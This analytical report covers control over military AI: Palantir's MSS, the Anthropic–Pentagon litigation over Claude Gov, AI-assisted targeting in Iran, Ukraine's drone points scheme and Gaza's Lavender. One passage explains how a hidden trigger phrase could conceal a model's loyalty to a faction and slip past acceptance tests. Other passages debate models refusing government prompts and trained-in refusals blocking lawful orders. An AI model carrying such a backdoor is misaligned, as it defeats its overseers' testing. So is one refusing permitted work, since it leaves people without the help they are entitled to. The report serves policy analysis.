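Palantir's standard license lets it suspend its products immediately if the customer breaks the agreement, if a law or government order requires it, or "to prevent harm to Palantir or its business". The last ground is very broad. Whether Palantir could enforce a suspension depends on where the software runs. If Palantir hosts it, the company can probably cut off access itself. If it runs on a military network, administrators could lock out Palantir's engineers and keep using the installed version. The system would gradually deteriorate as data formats changed and nobody repaired the connections.

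Federal contract law, however, limits suppliers' control. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working during a dispute, and that stopping would probably be a serious breach. The corresponding clause for commercial purchases has long taken precedence over a supplier's license terms. The obligation to keep working might not have covered the NGC2 prototype, though, because the Army used an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules.

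Google's departure from Project Maven, the program that produced MSS, shows how a contractor can lawfully withdraw. After thousands of employees objected, Google kept working and then declined to seek another contract, which gave the Pentagon time to find other suppliers, including Palantir. Replacing MSS in the same way would be harder now because so many headquarters use it.

A sudden shutdown would also be very expensive for the supplier. The Pentagon records each contractor's performance and consults those records when awarding new work. Investors would probably react badly too. Palantir's shares were down more than 7% two days after the first report of Chiulli's memo, although the memo concerned only a prototype.

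Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, doesn't seem to want a veto over foreign wars. In March 2026 he told Fortune that the Defense Department should have "wide license" to use AI against foreign enemies. But he also said technology companies should limit themselves when agencies use their products inside the United States (Mathews 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*).

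A coup at home would test that view. The standard license forbids customers from violating people's constitutional rights, so Palantir might have grounds to suspend MSS if a faction turned it against Americans. The company's executives would have to decide, perhaps within hours, which officials were still the lawful customer. If they chose wrongly, they would cut off the forces trying to stop the coup.

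## What the Anthropic litigation established about a model supplier's control

Whether a supplier could cut off a military force became a legal question in 2026, when the Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over its operations. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the court records show what a company can do to a model once the military is running it. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It still argued that the company could build unwanted behavior into a later version, a claim that is harder to dismiss.

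### "Any lawful use" and the two refusals

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

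In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the request into a requirement that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The Pentagon maintained that the president and the military, not a company, should choose among lawful uses. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, defends this position on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may turn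 down the government's business, but argues that a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of an essential product leaves the military unsure whether it can rely on that product.

An "any lawful use" rule lets the government decide, at least at first, what is lawful. Courts and Congress can normally correct a bad legal opinion, but a faction that had taken over the department could act on its own lawyers' advice for days or weeks before they stepped in. Some of those acts would have breached Anthropic's contract terms, though the company might never have found out.

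The two sides were still negotiating on February 27, when President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### The government's case

The government's written rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He said the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

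Two incidents made this seem more plausible to the Pentagon. In a later declaration, Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. During an attack, that requirement would have given Anthropic something close to a veto over that use, but only if the commander chose to honor the contract and call. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

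In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, officials understandably disliked hearing during a war that a supplier was asking questions about their operation.

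### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is available when the important facts aren't in dispute. These were the main technical facts about Claude on military systems:

- A deployed model is static. It doesn't learn or degrade by itself.
- Anthropic can't access the model, alter it or shut it down.
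- Anthropic can't read the prompts that military users type. Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score, but the company can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything.
- Anthropic can't patch a model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which completely replaces the old one.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of people and with a baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
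- The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

Most of these facts come from declarations by two Anthropic executives, Jared Kaplan and Thiyagu Ramasamy, not from an independent inspection. But the Pentagon offered no evidence against the declarations, even though it had access to the systems, was auditing them for malicious changes and had a strong incentive to contradict the executives.

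The government also changed its argument. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summary judgment stage, government lawyers were writing that Anthropic's real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". The March 17 claim was wrong, or at least the government would no longer defend it.

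These findings don't apply to every way of using a language model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used that version in 2025, Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A military unit that used a commercial service over the internet would depend much more on the supplier than one using Claude Gov.

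The organizations that run the model have the abilities that Anthropic lacks, as the table shows. The table's last column is partly inference, because the lawsuit was about Anthropic and not about the companies between it and the military.

| Ability | Anthropic, once Claude Gov is in use | Who probably has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model act | None | Users, and whoever connects the model to other software |
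| Stop it | None | Military administrators, the platform's operator, the cloud provider |
| Change it | Can only offer a replacement | Officials who approve replacements; the operator, by changing the model's instructions or tools |
| See what it is doing | None | Administrators, and possibly the operator and cloud provider |

On a platform such as MSS, Palantir might therefore have more day-to-day control over a language model than the company that trained it.

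Civilian agencies showed how easily a customer can cut off a model. On a Friday afternoon, Trump posted the order to stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders called for firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Claude. Its administrators could presumably have blocked the model just as quickly, but the department evidently wanted time to find replacements.

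In a coup, neither Anthropic nor a faction that had infiltrated the company could paralyze loyal forces by switching off their copy of Claude. But if a faction inside the Pentagon used Claude Gov to plan arrests, Anthropic couldn't stop it and probably wouldn't know. The administrators and contractors who run the system would be best placed to notice.

### Why the appeals court found a risk anyway

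Anthropic challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit and lost, two to one, on September 25. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude posed a national security risk. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude to prevent actions the company doesn't want it to take. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The recent dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

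These reasons apply even if Anthropic has no remote off switch, because the restrictions are already in the model when the military installs it. Claude could refuse a request during a battle because of training that Anthropic finished months earlier. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions are fair, but they also apply to other companies' language models. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model.

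The majority had better evidence that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude than that it had done so for the two disputed uses. Katsas cited training that prevents Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, but the Pentagon hadn't asked Anthropic to change that training. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom, so Claude might refuse to help with mass surveillance. But Lin found that Anthropic's bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contractual limits that the company couldn't enforce technically. Claude did refuse prompts from the CDC, though this was the commercial version.

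Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what the law covers. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her dissent in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Henderson read the law as a defense against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. According to Lin, Anthropic was willing to insist on its restrictions but had no technical ability to enforce them on Claude Gov.

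### Two laws and two standards of review

The courts reached different results partly because Hegseth had used two laws that define supply-chain risk differently. Lin applied Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert sabotage, under which a company doesn't become an adversary by openly arguing over contract terms, however stubbornly.

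The appeals court applied Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The section refers to "any person", rather than an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive, and so considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

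That criticism has some merit, since most of the verbs in the definition describe hostile acts. But the majority's reading fits a real military problem, because a commander whose software does not carry out an order is in much the same position whether the programmer intended sabotage or acted on conscience. The weakness of this reading is that it could cover almost any supplier that puts limits on its product.

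The judges also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon. The majority gave it "more deference" because the case involved "assessments of national security". Lin accepted that courts owe deference on such questions but thought the Pentagon needed some articulable reason to expect sabotage. Lin had also found evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, for example, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

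The courts also differed on the constitutional questions. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and should have given it notice before acting. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also held that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterward were enough. The courts reviewed different sets of actions. Lin's case included Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government conceded that the ban on contractors had no legal basis.

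Lin also found that Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under Section 3252, but Michael wrote the assessment instead. He was the department's lead negotiator on the Anthropic contract at the time, so he was judging whether the other side in his own negotiation was a threat. An independent office might have caught the mistake about remote access before the designation rather than in court.

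Both rulings still stand. Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation, while the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion under Section 4713 and later left it in place. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

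### What a supplier can still do

A company's main influence over a deployed model comes from training its successor. The government eventually centered its case on this, arguing that Anthropic could secretly build its own views on morals and policy into a model before delivering it. Lin didn't rule this out as a technical matter, and wrote that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. But the government had no reason to think Anthropic would do so, and no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss it.

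Tests could miss a problem even if there is no evidence that they would. Suppose a new model misbehaves on one in every 10,000 prompts of a certain kind. A test with 1,000 such prompts has less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and testers would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. If the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular name or phrase, testers who never think to include it could miss the problem however many prompts they try. A supplier, or a few of its engineers, could in principle use such a trigger to hide a model's loyalty to some person or group.

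The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, which gives it some protection from the supplier. It can keep the old one until it is satisfied with the tests, or buy from another company. That limits how fast a supplier can act, but it also gives considerable power to whoever approves the replacement. If the same official picks the tests and reads the results, a faction might need help from only that official and a few engineers at the supplier.

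Refusing to supply new models takes effect even more slowly. A static model keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, though it gradually falls behind newer models and its information becomes outdated. The government may also be able to resist a refusal. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't cooperate while agencies phased Claude out. A refusal could weaken a force over months or years, but it wouldn't stop a coup that succeeds or fails in a few days.

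A model's training is the only influence its supplier still has during an operation. Unlike a contract, it doesn't depend on the user's honesty or on Anthropic finding out about misuse. If a model reliably refused to list political opponents for arrest, it would refuse both a minister and a mutinous colonel, and neither could override the refusal with an order. This would be a useful safeguard against a coup, although a faction could disguise the request, switch to another model or do the work by hand.

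But the same refusal could hurt a legitimate government if a model misclassified a lawful plan to arrest coup leaders as political repression. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to learn of every trained-in restriction before it installs a model. Anthropic also has good reason to tell customers what its models do badly. Both could get much of what they want if the supplier disclosed its restrictions and someone outside the purchasing office tested for them.

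### OpenAI, Google and the terms that matter

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. This competitor's opinion, written on the day of Trump's order against Anthropic, doesn't establish what the layer can do. Lin's order mentions the OpenAI deal only in passing and doesn't cover Google's contract, so the litigation doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google can update, monitor or stop its models.

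The January rule applies to any contract for AI services, so it should have given OpenAI and Google the same starting point. If officials also enforce NSPM-11's ban on supplier interference, neither company should have the power that Michael feared Anthropic had.

A supplier whose contract allows any lawful use can still have considerable technical control. If a safety layer runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier might be able to see prompts and block some of them. If the layer is part of a copy that the military runs, administrators might be able to switch it off without telling the supplier. Google also sells cloud computing, so it could both make a model and host it. It might then be able to cut off access, which Anthropic couldn't do to Claude Gov.

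## How AI targeting and drone systems have been used in war

Contracts and court records describe what a supplier could do to a military system, but not who makes the decisions when an army uses one in a war. The United States and Ukraine have organized those decisions very differently. American headquarters used one shared platform, MSS, to plan strikes on Iran in 2026. In Ukraine, hundreds of units fly drones that they often choose, modify and program themselves, and a ministry rewards them for hitting the targets it values most.

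### How a target moves through MSS

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the military, combines jobs that used to need separate programs. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimated that analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it, according to CSIS.

The table shows who can configure each step. Public descriptions of MSS seldom specify permissions, so the last column is partly inference.

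| Step | What happens | Who can configure it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | MSS puts video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Agencies that agree to share data; engineers who connect it |
| Machine detection | Vision models mark possible targets, and language models look for patterns among thousands of marks | Whoever trains the models; users, who choose which algorithms to run |
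| Human validation | Analysts accept or reject the marks | The headquarters, which sets the number of analysts and the time they get; administrators, who decide what data each analyst sees |
| Weapon pairing | An algorithm proposes and ranks weapons | Engineers who write the ranking rules |
| Approval | MSS passes the request up the chain of command | The commander, who delegates engagement authority; whoever sets up the workflow |
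| Damage assessment | Analysts study images of the result and store their findings | The headquarters, which decides how much effort to spend on looking |

The data feeds are the hardest part for a commander to check. If an agency keeps a warning in a database that isn't connected to MSS, the map looks the same as if the warning didn't exist.

Soldiers have more influence over detection. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how soldiers in XVIII Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched off algorithms that were losing accuracy. This gives soldiers real control, but only over errors they can see.

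Pentagon data published in 2024 gave users of the Maven targeting system good reason to check its output. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. Today's models are probably much better, which makes careful checking feel less worthwhile.

Once an analyst has confirmed a target, MSS helps choose the weapon. In a demonstration described by Al-Monitor, a Pentagon official said Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow with options for the commander. The commander can reject every option, but the software's ranking affects which one looks best. For example, a large bomb might be five minutes away, and a smaller one that would spare the house next door might be twelve minutes away. If the software ranks weapons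 by how soon they can arrive, it lists the large bomb first.

Some of the work of configuring MSS may be moving from engineers to ordinary staff. CSIS describes a tool called Maven Logic that lets people build, test and release functions based on language models without writing code. A staff officer could use it to build an assistant that summarizes reports about a site. If that assistant left out old reports to save space, officers who relied on the summaries might never know. It isn't clear who has to approve such a function before others can use it.

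### Twenty people against two thousand

XVIII Airborne Corps developed MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practiced finding targets, choosing weapons and getting permission to fire, and the later stages used live rounds against practice targets. Probasco assessed these exercises and found that about 20 people with MSS matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell dealt with time-critical targets, which might soon move or disappear.

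Probasco doesn't specify whether "performance" means the number of targets, the speed of decisions or their accuracy. The conditions also differed, since the Iraq cell worked during a war and the corps fired at practice targets. Probasco's team watched one development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed people who had built, managed or used MSS. The interviewees knew the system well, but many had a stake in its success.

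The two head counts may not cover the same kinds of work either. The 2,000 might include people who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere, while the 20 were the members of the corps' own cell. At least 21 companies also helped develop MSS, and Palantir engineers accompanied the corps on exercises and several deployments abroad. If 21 companies each had ten people on the project, including them would raise the corps' count from 20 to 230, and the reduction would be about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

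The figure of 20 is still meaningful because most of the engineers had finished their work before anyone chose a target, so the corps didn't need their agreement to each strike. It needed the engineers again when the weather changed and a model stopped working properly. A small group could therefore run such a system for a while with little outside help, but would have more trouble adapting it to a new situation.

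Army leaders hoped to go much further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 members of the cell worked alone and did nothing but judge targets, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Fifty thousand users with different rights

MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 50,000 a year later, but these totals don't show how many people could order or alter a strike. MSS can show people different data and controls based on their role and security clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise without seeing everything the Americans could. Many users may have nothing to do with targeting. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans to use MSS in Army training and education. It also describes National Guard staff learning to process data on subjects from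 weather to troop locations.

The Pentagon hasn't published how many accounts can confirm a target, approve an attack or change other people's permissions. There may be very few that can change permissions. Even when a system has many users, few of them might notice an abuse, because an administrator may be able to limit what most of them see.

### The campaign against Iran

The military had used Maven in combat before the Iran war. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said computer vision had helped identify them. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes.

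The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was much larger. American forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the American total at 5,500 targets by March 11, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 after a month. If these counts are comparable, American forces averaged fewer than 500 targets a day after the first day. A drop like this would be expected if planners had prepared a long target list before the war.

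Accounts of the software's role vary. The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model inside MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said, more cautiously, that the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. There is no public breakdown of how often MSS prioritized known targets, such as air bases, and how often it discovered new ones, such as hidden launchers.

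Formal authority was clearer. President Trump ordered the campaign, and the chain of command ran through Hegseth to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who could delegate engagement authority to subordinates. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed who approved individual strikes or how long they took to decide. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence and confirm that the targets were legitimate.

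By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". The software had helped the military work through its list quickly, but the war continued, and people still had to decide what to do next. Feldstein thinks leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. If so, MSS influenced strategy by making it unusually easy to increase one measure of success, the number of targets struck.

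### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. Most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

The school was on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes Bloomberg's September investigation of the strike. By 2017, new walls and entrances appear to have separated the school from the base. Satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded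 them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passed the site to Central Command with a code that labeled the school building a military target, according to The New York Times (2026). So the known error started with an outdated label that people had failed to correct, not with a vision model mistaking a school for a base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it.

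Nobody has shown that anyone mislabeled the school on purpose. But a deliberately false label could have reached Central Command in the same way, so a faction with access to the target database might be able to steer a strike without access to the AI models.

Staff cuts and a faster pace had weakened the checks that might have caught the mistake. Under Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the attack. By cutting these staff, Hegseth had changed how the force chose targets without altering any software. Commanders also worked so fast that they had only minutes for vetting that used to take hours.

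The accounts of warnings are harder to reconcile. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". In Bloomberg's account, some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from the one these people were using.

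Who had control depends on which account is right. If officers saw a warning and attacked anyway, they had effective control and used it badly. If they relied on a check that didn't exist, more of the control lay with the people who had decided what Maven should look for, and some officers apparently didn't know what those people had decided.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, which is consistent with what is known about the label. After the strike, however, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems that human reviewers have missed. This was probably an improvement, but it also gave Palantir's engineers a bigger role in deciding what counts as a reason to reject a target.

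The Pentagon could have asked for such functions earlier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features to prevent such harm and so "they don't get them". Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward.

Detailed records help outsiders hold a force to account only if the people who keep the records share them. The Pentagon investigated the Minab school strike but hadn't released its findings by November 26. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Lawmakers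 demanded the findings that same week, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

### When officers and software disagree

The best evidence of who is in control would come from cases in which an officer and the software disagreed, since an officer's approval alone doesn't show it. Few such cases are public. In one, at Scarlet Dragon, soldiers switched off algorithms they no longer trusted. There is no equally clear example from the Iran war of a commander openly rejecting an MSS recommendation, or trying to and failing.

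Many of the relevant records are probably classified, and the people who do talk have their own interests. Palantir wants to sell Maven and avoid blame for Minab, while officers may prefer to blame either the software or the intelligence agency that supplied the label. The share of proposed targets that officers rejected each day would be a useful statistic. If that share was much lower on February 28 than in the slower weeks that followed, and the proposals were equally good in both periods, this would suggest that the faster pace had reduced officers' control.

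### Ukrainian units that program their own drones

A Ukrainian brigade can do much of the work that American forces divide among several offices. It gets drones from the state, buys others with its own budget and receives more from charities. Workshops near the front fit new cameras, antennas and explosives. Technicians also reprogram the drones, often using open-source flight software. They may, for example, move the control link to a frequency that Russian forces aren't jamming. The technician may work in the same basement as the pilot who will fly the drone the next day.

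The brigade can therefore fly, stop and modify its drones without asking Kyiv. It still depends on others for parts and satellite links, and foreign suppliers have sometimes restricted what Ukraine could use. Its technicians' changes usually affect only its own drones, so a faction that wanted to take over the country's drones this way would need help in a great many workshops.

The pilots still choose many of the targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more" because Russian forces camouflage them. This admission is more credible because drone companies have a reason to exaggerate what their software can do. If the software improves, pilots may have less to decide, and the software's supplier would gain more of the control.

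### Delta, Brave1 and the points scheme

Ukraine's units are independent in many ways, but they exchange maps, video and targets through the defense ministry's Delta software, which began as a volunteer project. If administrators locked a brigade out, its pilots could still fly and talk by radio, but they would lose access to much of what neighboring units had found.

Brave1 is a government program that supports defense technology companies. In 2025 it opened an online marketplace where units can compare and order drones, jammers and ground robots. Units can pay with points they earn by attacking Russian forces. A crew uploads a video of a strike, and reviewers check it and award points. When a unit spends points on equipment, the state pays the manufacturer.

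In the spring of 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points, damaging one earned 20 and killing a soldier earned 6. A Vampire, a large drone that drops bombs, cost 43 points. The government can change these values whenever its priorities change. It had already raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 6, and later doubled it to 12. If the reward for destroying a tank stayed at 40, it fell from the equivalent of killing 20 soldiers to the equivalent of killing between three and four.

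Setting point values resembles setting a threshold in targeting software, because one office chooses numbers that affect thousands of decisions. Unlike a threshold, the points encourage crews to choose certain targets but don't bind them. A crew can ignore a tank to protect its own infantry, and a brigade commander can order the crew to guard a supply road even if doing so earns hardly any points.

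Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran the scheme and became defense minister in January 2026, said the number of Russian soldiers killed doubled in a month after the first increase. That would make the incentive very powerful, but Fedorov had an interest in its success. Russia may also have sent more infantry forward that month, or crews may have filmed more of their attacks because the videos were worth more. Some soldiers complained that units argued over who deserved credit and hit vehicles that were already out of action. Such behavior shows the points influence crews, though not always as the ministry wants.

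The scheme restores some central control over which types of targets units attack, but little over individual attacks. It does more to help the ministry see what the force is doing. Thousands of videos show officials which units hit their targets and which drones work, information that would otherwise stay with the brigades. Officials can then give successful units more equipment.

Shared components could centralize control further. In 2025 the Pentagon hired Auterion, a drone software company, to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that help drones home in on their targets. If many brigades fit the same kit, a flaw in its software could affect all of them, even though they bought and built their drones separately. An update could also spread quickly, unless the brigades' technicians had to install it.

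A minister who wanted to seize power couldn't do much with points alone, because offering 500 points for an attack on parliament would reveal the plot to every crew that saw the list of rewards. It would be safer to quietly change who gets the equipment, by raising the rewards for targets that only certain brigades can reach or by approving their videos more readily. Over several months, those brigades would accumulate more and better drones. Their crews would still have to agree to use the drones against their own government, but the brigades that might stop them would have fewer drones.

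## Who set the targeting thresholds in Gaza

Unlike Ukraine's point values, the numbers the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza directly determined whom it could bomb and how many bystanders could die. The bombing followed the attack of October 7, 2023, in which Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. One number, the *score threshold*, was the rating at which software marked a person as a suspected militant. Another, the *civilian limit*, was the number of civilian deaths an officer could risk in one strike without special permission. The high command set the civilian limit in written orders. Intelligence officers whose rank is unclear seem to have changed the score threshold, while others pressed them for more targets.

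Most of the evidence comes from three investigations that rely heavily on anonymous sources. Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Kingsley (2024) drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 soldiers and officials for the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024 drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully verify such claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. Agreement between the investigations makes their claims more credible, although the same officer may have been a source for more than one.

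### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Engineers train it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then searches for people who resemble them. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a score, as can changing phones often.

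Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably uses "positive unlabeled learning". This method trains on data about some confirmed militants and a much larger group of unclassified people. That makes errors hard to measure, because a high score for an unclassified person could be a mistake or could correctly identify a militant.

The Gospel recommends buildings and other fixed targets, such as tunnels, rocket sites and the family homes of suspected militants. The Washington Post describes it more broadly, as a system that combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms, including Lavender, and lets analysts search a huge intelligence database called "the pool". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

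"Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when a marked person's phone enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but couldn't confirm other technical details. The tool tracks a phone, so it can lead the officer to the wrong person if the owner has given the phone to a relative.

All three are decision-support systems, since people still approved the strikes and pilots carried them out. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had considered hiring Palantir but built its own software. Private suppliers therefore had less power over these systems than they have over MSS, although Microsoft later restricted some of the cloud services the unit used.

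### How the score threshold moved

In a lecture in February 2023, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center, known publicly as "Col. Yoav", described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. "We" could mean the data scientists or the army as a whole, so the lecture doesn't show who set the threshold.

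The data scientists influenced the scores before anyone picked a threshold. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. A model trained on this data will give higher scores to other people who communicate like those workers. Raising the threshold won't necessarily exclude them, because some may score as high as gunmen.

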